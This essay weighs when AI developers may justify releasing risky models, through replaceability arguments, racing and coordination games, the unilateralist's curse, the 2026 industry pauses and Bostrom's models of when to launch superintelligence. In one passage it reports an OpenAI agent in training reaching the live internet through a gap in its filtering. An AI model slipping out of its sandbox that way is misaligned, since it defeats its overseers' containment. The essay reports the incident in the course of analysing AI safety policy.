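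A good average record also doesn't rule out serious faults. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It kept driving on city streets, so passengers there lost no service. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

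### Why the case transfers poorly to catastrophic risks

RAND's argument works well for harms that are frequent and limited in size. If a medical chatbot sometimes gives bad advice, its developer can compare its error rate with that of doctors, release the chatbot once it makes fewer errors than they do, and keep improving it. A catastrophe is different because the developer may not get a chance to learn from it. A recall after one bad car crash can prevent a hundred more, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone corrects the mistake.

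Waymo's data can show that its cars are safer than human drivers because human drivers crash often enough to provide a comparison. Past crashes also help predict future ones. But for a rare catastrophe, such as an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, even ten safe years would provide little evidence about the risk.

The benefits and harms of a driverless car are also closely linked. Each trip replaces a human driver who might have crashed, so a safer car reduces the harm people already face. A biology model that helps researchers find medicines doesn't replace the people who might use it to build a weapon. Those people would also look for weaknesses in its safeguards and share what they found, while pedestrians have no reason to try to make a driverless car crash.

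## Whether "someone else will release it" justifies release

A developer whose model would do more harm than good, judged on its own, may still argue that releasing it is justified because a rival will soon release something similar. The argument combines a factual claim, that others will release such a model, with a moral claim, that this makes the developer's own release acceptable. The first can be true without the second. A getaway driver may be right that the gang could easily have found another driver, but few people would accept that as an excuse.

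### Whether others really will

A developer's prediction that a rival will release a similar model has to be quite specific to excuse the developer's own release. The rival's model must be able to do the same damage, have safeguards that are no better, and come out at about the same time. The rival must also be one that would release its model whatever the developer does. If the rival is waiting to see who goes first, the developer may cause the release it predicted.

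The short gaps between leading companies make it likely that someone else will build a comparable model, but not that everyone will be able to use it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's general release and give users different levels of access because US officials had decided that its capabilities were similar to those that led them to restrict Anthropic's models. A company that had released its own model because it expected GPT-5.6 to be available to everyone would have relied on a mistaken expectation.

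Companies are also poor judges of this question. Williams and colleagues warn that biases may lead them to overestimate their own safety measures and underestimate their competitors', and that competitive pressure could make this worse.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams published a well-known objection to the moral claim in 1973. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He is in poor health, and his small children suffer because his wife has to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

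A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Bernard Williams disagreed, arguing that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George may have built his life around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons. Asking him to set them aside because of another chemist's plans is an attack on his integrity.

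Bernard Williams didn't think people should always refuse to take part. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives, and their captain offers to free 19 of them if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, but objected to treating the answer as obvious. MacAskill (2013) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that Jim makes nobody worse off, since the person he shoots would have died anyway.

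A developer is rarely in Jim's position, because it is guessing what its rival will do and profits from going ahead. The point about integrity also applies better to people than to companies, which have no lives to build around a commitment. An engineer, for example, can refuse to work on a release because it goes against everything she cares about.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) defended the consequentialist view that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference, but argued that people often overlook the difference they make. According to Pomona College's lecture summary *Making No Difference* (2021), one of his reasons is that small effects can spiral. When a political party loses votes, it looks like a lost cause and loses more. Similarly, one company's release could persuade a hesitant rival to release its own system.

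Glover also saw that people who accepted his principle might use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. He discussed keeping it secret from most people. A company that publishes its release rules can't do that, because its rivals will read them and plan accordingly.

### Doing it more safely than the replacement

MacAskill defends taking some morally controversial jobs. He imagines Sophie, who could work as an engineer for an oil company and give much of her salary to charity. If she turns the job down, someone who cares less about carbon emissions will take it. Taking the job therefore makes nobody worse off, and it helps the people who receive her donations.

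MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. MacAskill thinks anyone who objects to doing harmful work for a good cause has to explain why Schindler was right to run the factories.

MacAskill doesn't extend the argument to careers such as contract killing, and he grants for the sake of argument that George should refuse. He also accepts that causing harm may be worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. For example, it doesn't seem right to bomb a factory and kill 100 civilians to save 101 others. This matters for AI because a release usually changes who gets hurt, even if it reduces the total, so on this view being slightly safer than the rival isn't enough to justify release.

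By taking the job, George keeps the zealous chemist from getting it, but a careful company that releases a model doesn't stop a careless one from releasing its own. Suppose the careless company's model would cause 40 serious accidents a year, and the careful company's would cause ten with the same number of users. If the careful company attracts half of the users, there will be 20 + 5 = 25 accidents instead of 40. But attackers have no reason to switch to a model with better safeguards. If the careless model enables 40 attacks a year, it will probably still enable about 40, and the careful one may add a few more. "We are safer than the alternative" is therefore a stronger argument when the risk is accidents than when it is deliberate misuse.

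Amodei relies on a different effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and that this encourages others to race too.

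Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks a leading company has the most influence, but that other companies still have some. His argument is a good reason to adopt practices that others can copy, but a company can often do that without releasing a particular dangerous model.

### Harm that developers cause together

Sometimes a group does obvious harm even though no member seems to make a difference. In Glover's example, 100 villagers each have 100 beans for lunch, and 100 bandits arrive. If each bandit eats one villager's lunch, each clearly does harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers lose the same 10,000 beans, but no villager notices what any one bandit took. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the harm equal to one lunch.

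This principle covers releases that each add a little risk, but it is less clear what it implies when two models would enable the same attack, because withholding just one would prevent nothing. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected dividing harm into shares. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did anything wrong.

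By the same reasoning, two companies that release models enabling the same attack both act wrongly, because the attack wouldn't have happened if both had held back. The argument is weaker if an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available, since the companies couldn't prevent the attack even if both held back.

Parfit's position has critics, later including Parfit himself. Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about cases like the two shooters. According to the New Statesman, the philosopher Jeff McMahan questioned another of Parfit's examples. One torturer causes a single victim excruciating pain by turning a dial from zero to 1,000. Another turns 1,000 victims' dials from zero to one, a change none of them can feel. McMahan doubts that the first torturer is doing nothing worse than the second. In the draft *What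 We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

Consequentialists can still object to many of these releases because each might make a difference. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which the results are bad if enough people act, but no individual seems to affect the outcome. Suppose criminals will start a campaign that kills 1,000 people once five companies have released suitable models. A company with a 1 in 10 chance that its release will determine whether the campaign happens should count that release as causing 100 expected deaths. This objection doesn't apply if the company is certain that five others will release.

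Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, because the other four also failed to protect him. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, especially if a company recognises a risk, adds safeguards and then weakens them because a competitor has none.

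The AI researcher David Krueger argues that a small marginal risk does not excuse a developer. He imagines a biology laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The staff's conduct would not become acceptable if they learned that another laboratory was just as careless.

Krueger is right about the laboratory, but a correct calculation of marginal risk gives the same answer. Either laboratory could start a pandemic alone, so fixing one would remove almost all of the risk it creates. His objection is stronger when the baseline risk is already enormous. In the earlier example of three developers racing to build superintelligence, the third developer's small marginal risk is hardly a defence, because the other two could make a similar argument.

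One commenter replied to Krueger that people who work on advanced AI justify it by their belief that they are improving the chances of a good future, not by saying that they add little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticising the use of marginal risk in policy, not anyone's personal reasons. The commenter's defence is also harder to establish than the marginal-risk argument, because a developer would have to show that its work makes the future safer, rather than only that it adds little risk.

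### When each developer expects the other to release

Even developers that care only about what is good for the world can reason their way to a bad result. Suppose companies A and B have similar models. The table shows how their choices affect the number of serious break-ins prevented each year. Negative numbers mean additional break-ins.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0 | −40 |
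| **A releases** | −40 | −30 |

If A expects B to release, A should release too, because a second product helps defenders and improves the total from −40 to −30. B reasons the same way about A. Both releases pass the net-benefit test, but together they cause 30 more break-ins than if both companies had withheld. If each had expected the other to withhold, neither release would have passed.

To justify releasing, A has to be fairly confident, though not certain, that B will release. If the chance that B releases is p, A's expected result is −40 + 10p if it releases and −40p if it withholds. The two are equal when p is 0.8, so A should withhold if it thinks there is only a 70% chance that B will release.

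Two such companies could solve the problem if each promised to withhold as long as the other did, and each could check that the other was keeping the promise. Profit makes this harder. Suppose each company values being the only seller as much as preventing 60 break-ins, and sharing the market as much as preventing 15. Releasing alone is then worth 60 − 40 = 20 to A, so A will release even if it is sure that B won't. Both companies release and end up with 15 − 30 = −15 each, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

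Krueger suggests that extremely dangerous projects are more like the first version of the example, because few people would take an 80% risk of extinction even if they could be first. Developers of such projects would need assurance about what the others will do more than penalties.

Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom if companies judge their safeguards against their competitors'. The least responsible company then sets the standard, and if one company lowers its safeguards, many others could quickly follow. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

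*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause together when one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer pauses some of its work, the others are told and pause related work, and everyone resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. One version is voluntary and relies on public pressure, so a company might still defect if it expects to profit from doing so.

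### Racing and the cost of safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety work to do. More safety work reduces the risk of disaster if the team wins, but also reduces the team's chance of winning.

Suppose complete safety takes ten months of work, and each month removes ten percentage points of risk. The leading team is three months ahead, and both teams know it. If each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the leader can do only three months of safety work before the other team overtakes it, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

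Now suppose each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. The leader can do six months of safety work, which reduces the chance of disaster to 40%. To overtake it, the second team would have to do less than three months of safety work and accept more than a 70% chance of disaster. The second team does better by letting the leader win, because a 60% chance of the leader's safe victory is worth as much to it as a 30% chance of its own, and overtaking would give it less than 30%.

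In the model, more teams, more hostility between them, and more information about how far along each team is can all increase the danger. Information can do so because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. The model assumes that the first team to finish gets everything, but companies selling ordinary chatbots are under less pressure because the second company to release can still find customers.

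### When the most optimistic estimate decides

Developers can release too much even if they aren't competing. If several developers can each make a capability available to the world, and each acts on its own estimate of the net benefit, the most optimistic developer determines whether the capability is released. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

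Suppose five companies have equivalent models, and publishing the weights of any one of them would cause a net loss of 100 lives. Each company's estimate of the net benefit is correct on average but has a standard deviation of 100 lives, so each has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do more good than harm. If their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one company will publish. If they agreed to publish only when at least three of the five were in favour, the chance of publication would be about 3%.

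The unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that someone else will release a dangerous model, but it also gives a developer a reason to doubt its own judgement. If four companies with similar models and similar evidence have decided not to publish, the fifth should ask whether it is the one with the largest error. Their restraint is weaker evidence against publishing if they held back for commercial reasons, such as wanting to charge for access.

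Giving every company a veto would create the opposite problem, because the company with the most pessimistic estimate could then block release. A majority vote or an independent regulator avoids both extremes.

### What happened when companies held back in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September, the second time in three months it had halted development, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The first halt, in July, followed the attack on Hugging Face. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the second followed an incident in which an agent in training reached the live internet through a gap in the filtering. The agent was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed this couldn't happen.

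"Someone else will do it" is a poor argument against pauses like OpenAI's. If OpenAI stops an agent from escaping, that escape doesn't happen at another company instead. The pauses are weak evidence about whether one company can slow down others, because OpenAI paused to fix its own systems.

Anthropic's delay was more deliberate, as no incident had prompted it. Amodei announced in November that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

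The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a six-week delay by Anthropic would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic would lose much less than six weeks of progress because its other research would continue during the delay.

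The estimate suggests that a short delay by one company would barely postpone danger, but the delay would probably barely postpone benefits either. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to make the company's model better aligned and harder to steal. If that work succeeds, it could reduce the risk from that model even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

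Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's measures could matter more. The company will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI progress accelerated, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation by about two months.

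These delays are small compared with what Amodei hopes to gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take more than 120 three-day delays like Anthropic's, so his plan depends on coordination. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. But Amodei says agreeing on limits with other companies will require government support, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

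Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the weeks of the pause on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, someone would probably expose it. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question, which would also make it easier for rivals to trust each other's pauses.

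Some evidence suggests that companies would accept a joint slowdown. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Condon reports that by September the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown. If they mean it, their situation may be closer to the first version of the payoff table than to the prisoner's dilemma. However, supporting a slowdown that hasn't happened yet requires little of them.

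ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading can't show why they rose, but it doesn't support the idea that markets make even a short delay impossible.

### The argument about authoritarian rivals

Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. President Trump made a similar argument in September, when he said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

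The need to stay ahead of rivals is mainly an argument for developing AI, not for releasing it. A country can stay ahead by training better models without giving the public access. Publishing a model's weights would even help the country's rivals, who could download them. But release brings in revenue that pays for the next model, so a developer that uses this argument should estimate how much its lead depends on the particular release.

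The argument also depends on what would happen if the cautious company stopped. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with a rough example. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly but only 60% when someone else does, Anthropic would lower the odds by stopping alone. This assumes that only one company will build it, just as only one person can have George's job. If both companies build such systems and either one can cause a catastrophe, the chance that everything goes well is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, assuming the risks are independent. In that case, Anthropic would raise the chance from 48% to 60% by staying out.

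Even if the United States must keep a lead over China, it has some room for caution. Amodei thinks American companies lead by six to twelve months, so a six-week delay equals between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The actual loss of lead would be smaller if the AI Futures Project's estimate is right. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

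Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. China's behaviour may depend partly on what it is offered. Condon reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe.

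## Deciding how long to wait and who gets access first

A release that passes the net-benefit test today might do more good next month, once the developer has improved the safeguards. The developer should keep waiting as long as another month's delay would reduce expected harm by more than it would reduce benefits.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. For each month of delay, 200 people die whom the model would have saved and no substitute could. Work on the safeguards makes an attack less likely, quickly at first and then more slowly.

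| Month of delay | Chance of attack by the end of the month | Expected deaths avoided | Lives lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70% | 300 | 200 |
| Second | 0.55% | 150 | 200 |

The developer should release the model after one month, because waiting a second month would lose more lives than it saves. The remaining risk is 700 expected deaths, so the release has to save more than 700 lives to pass the net-benefit test. The waiting rule is only a way to choose the best release date, and a release on that date may still fail the test.

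The developer should compare complete plans, because looking only one month ahead can be misleading. If an outside audit takes three months and produces no results until it ends, the first month seems to achieve nothing, even though the full audit may be worth the delay.

### Waiting for evidence

Waiting can also show whether a model is safe. Suppose a developer is thinking of publishing a model's weights. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe and will save 1,000 lives, and a 20% chance that it has an undiscovered dangerous ability and will cause 3,000 deaths. Publishing now saves an expected net 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200 lives, so it passes the test.

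A three-month study would show whether the model is safe, but the delay would mean 100 fewer lives saved if it is. The developer would then publish the model only if it was safe, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 900 = 720 lives. Waiting therefore saves 520 more lives in expectation than publishing immediately, even though immediate publication passed the test. Economists call this difference option value, because it comes from keeping the option not to publish.

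Option value is smaller when the developer can undo the release. If it served the model online, it could run the study after release and withdraw the model if the results were bad. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 300 deaths in those three months. Releasing immediately then saves 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 300 = 740 lives, slightly more than waiting does.

Waiting has no option value if the developer would release the model regardless of what the study found. The same is true if the only useful evidence comes from people using the model, although a small trial might provide some of that evidence at less risk.

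### What a year of delay costs

The best-known arguments about how long to wait concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, because a failure could kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential argument for patience in 2003, though its first step seems to favor haste. If humanity will one day settle other galaxies, every second of delay wastes starlight that could have supported people. His most conservative estimate was that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

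Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

This conclusion depends on humanity surviving for a very long time after the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will, according to the forum post *Summary*. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever, it can expect to last only about five centuries, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds only about five years to its expected future. Thorstad argues that the benefit of reducing risk is overwhelming only if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting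 safety. He finds three arguments for this view unconvincing.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive now, since they could die of old age before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he works out what follows if only existing people count. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

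His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends almost entirely on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%. For an ordinary release that added one month to everyone's life, it would be about 0.2%. The 97% figure therefore doesn't apply to releasing a model that might help researchers find a few medicines sooner.

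### Finding the best date

The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also calculated how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe falls to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 18.6%. A developer that starts with a 20% risk of killing everyone should therefore wait about eight months, until the risk falls to about 18.6%, and then launch.

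Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from AI against other extinction threats that superintelligence might prevent. Waiting exposes humanity to those threats for longer, but the model counts only extinction, not ordinary deaths. The table compares this approach with Bostrom's two arguments. It assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls each year by 10% of its remaining level, and that other threats have a 0.2% chance of causing extinction each year.

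| What a year of waiting costs | Launch when the risk reaches | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among existing people (Bostrom, 2026) | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Exposure to other extinction threats (Binder) | 1.9% | 23 years |
| A billionth of humanity's future (Bostrom, 2003) | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

The last row assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during those 160 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

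Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up technology in general could make humanity safer. Faster progress reduces the time spent at each dangerous stage. It also makes societies richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. Their argument is about speeding up all sectors equally, so it gives little support to releasing one dangerous model before its safeguards are ready.

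### How the assumptions change the wait

Bostrom added several complications to his model. The table shows their effects when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The second column, calculated from his formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if safety never improved.

| Assumption | Break-even risk without safety progress | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
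|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Additional years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting has a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. Discounted at 3% a year, all 1,400 are worth only about as much as 33 years lived now. Diminishing value reflects that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years.

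The wait also depends on how fast safety improves, and it is longest at intermediate rates. In the simplest timing model, a developer facing a 50% risk should launch immediately if safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. It should wait 9.4 years if the rate is 10%, but only 3.9 years if the rate is 50%, because the risk soon becomes low enough to launch.

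Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the model's recommendation. With a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, adding the 3% discount changes it from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Also assuming that life will be twice as good after launch changes it back to launching immediately, and adding diminishing value then produces a wait of 4.4 years. Anyone who uses the model should therefore try a range of assumptions before trusting its answer.

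Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one scenario, safety work cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for another year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is 1.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach of developing the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely.

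He also modelled a developer that doesn't know how risky its system is and runs periodic tests. Systems that pass can launch early, while those that fail have to wait. In one scenario, testing brought the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another it pushed it back from 3.9 years to 5.1. Testing improved the expected outcome in both scenarios, but only because the developer acted on the results.

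### Objections to counting only existing people

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and considerations such as the moral status of digital minds. He also warns that a pause could shift dangerous work to less careful developers, exempt military projects, or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

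These caveats don't satisfy Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he worries that policymakers will act on the conclusion while Bostrom can disown it. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

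The surgery comparison also leaves out the difference between one person's death and everyone's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because a person who dies can leave children behind. It adds that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusual tolerance for existential risk.

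One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching after eight months gives existing people an expected 1,120 years of life. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, leaving 1,008 years, the launch could wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6% instead of 18.6%.

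Another forum objection starts from Bostrom's remark that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. In his simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying, but anyone who cares about future generations has reason to think the first is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

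Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such risks are acceptable. He also thought there might be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technological progress to continue. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means the calculation can't settle whether to launch.

Other critics question the outcomes Bostrom compares. The forum post *Nick Bostrom* points out that he omits futures worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by one's enemies. Several commenters objected that people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom's model allows for this. In the scenario above, a developer facing a 50% risk should wait 1.3 years, or 6.3 years if other medicine has already reduced death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. One critic replied that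 Bostrom never estimated how likely such medical progress is.

The long lives might also go only to a few people. If, after a successful launch, 1% of people had 1,400 years left to live and everyone else still had 40, the average remaining life expectancy would be 53.6 years. The break-even risk would then fall from 97% to 25%, before counting any objection to the inequality.

Bostrom discusses a different conflict, between people who are old or seriously ill and people who are young and healthy. The first group may die during a delay that does the second very little harm. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the wait. One commenter who defended the paper argued that critics give too little weight to the billions of living people a pause could harm by delaying medical progress.

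### How much risk growth can justify

In a 2024 economic model by Charles Jones, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

A simplified one-off gamble shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, and an AI would permanently make everyone either ten or a hundred times richer if it didn't kill them. Economists use γ for the curvature of utility, which is how quickly additional consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar keeps all of its value if γ is 0, half if γ is 1, and a quarter if γ is 2.

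| γ | Highest acceptable risk if people become 10 times richer | If they become 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 94% |
| 1 | 28% | 43% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

When γ is 2 or more, people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming extremely rich, so the prospect of much greater wealth barely raises the risk of extinction they should accept. If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about 14%. A developer therefore can't defend a large risk just by predicting more growth.

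Unlike wealth, longer lives provide more of what extinction takes away. Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces death rates. This helps explain why Bostrom's break-even figures, which come from extra years of life rather than wealth, are so high.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studied what happens when nobody knows how productive safety research is. The regulator in Gan's scenario wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe but delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

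The company could instead begin with safety research alone and then follow its original development schedule. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it started development a year late, it could keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

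The company can meet both limits only if safety research is productive enough. On Gan's central assumption, it needs at least 17.2 months of full-time safety research and has 30 months before the deadline. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both limits. The figures come from forecasters' judgements, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. A regulator that promises both a strict limit and a short delay may therefore have to break one of them.

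### Starting with a small group

A developer can give different groups access on different dates. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how to adopt a new technology while society is still learning about its harms, and their work supports adopting it gradually.

Suppose ten industries could each gain $10 million a month from an AI system. There is a 20% chance the system has a hidden flaw, which would show up after a month and cost each industry using it $200 million. If all ten start at once, the expected loss from the flaw is $400 million. If one industry tries the system for a month first, the expected loss is $40 million, because the others can decide not to use it if the flaw appears. The trial costs the other nine industries $90 million in delayed benefits but avoids $360 million in expected losses.

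Restricted access works similarly, except that the developer can also choose the users who will do the most good for the least added risk. The invented figures below are for a model that is very good at finding security flaws.

| Group | Serious break-ins prevented per month | Serious break-ins added | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of widely used software | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Vetted security firms | 10 | 4 | 6 |
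| Everyone else | 5 | 20 | −15 |

Giving the model to everyone prevents 20 break-ins on balance, so general release passes the net-benefit test. But giving it only to the first two groups prevents 35, so the developer should start with those groups and apply the waiting rule to everyone else. If the maintainers fix enough flaws in two months to reduce the last group's added break-ins from 20 a month to four, giving that group access becomes worthwhile.

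In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Restricted access continued after the public got Fable 5 roughly two months later, because only a small group of defenders got Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

Early access probably gave defenders a head start over attackers who relied on open-weight models, since even the best open-weight models in June lacked Mythos Preview's large gains in hacking ability. That doesn't show how many break-ins Project Glasswing prevented. An estimate would have to compare the flaws defenders fixed with those they would have found using other tools, including GPT-5.5, a closed rival to Mythos Preview.

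A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards led to its temporary withdrawal in June. Two months of access for trusted defenders were unlikely to reveal that weakness, because the defenders had little reason to attack filters meant for the public. A restricted trial can show how useful a model is, but the developer also needs to pay outsiders to try to defeat the safeguards before general release.

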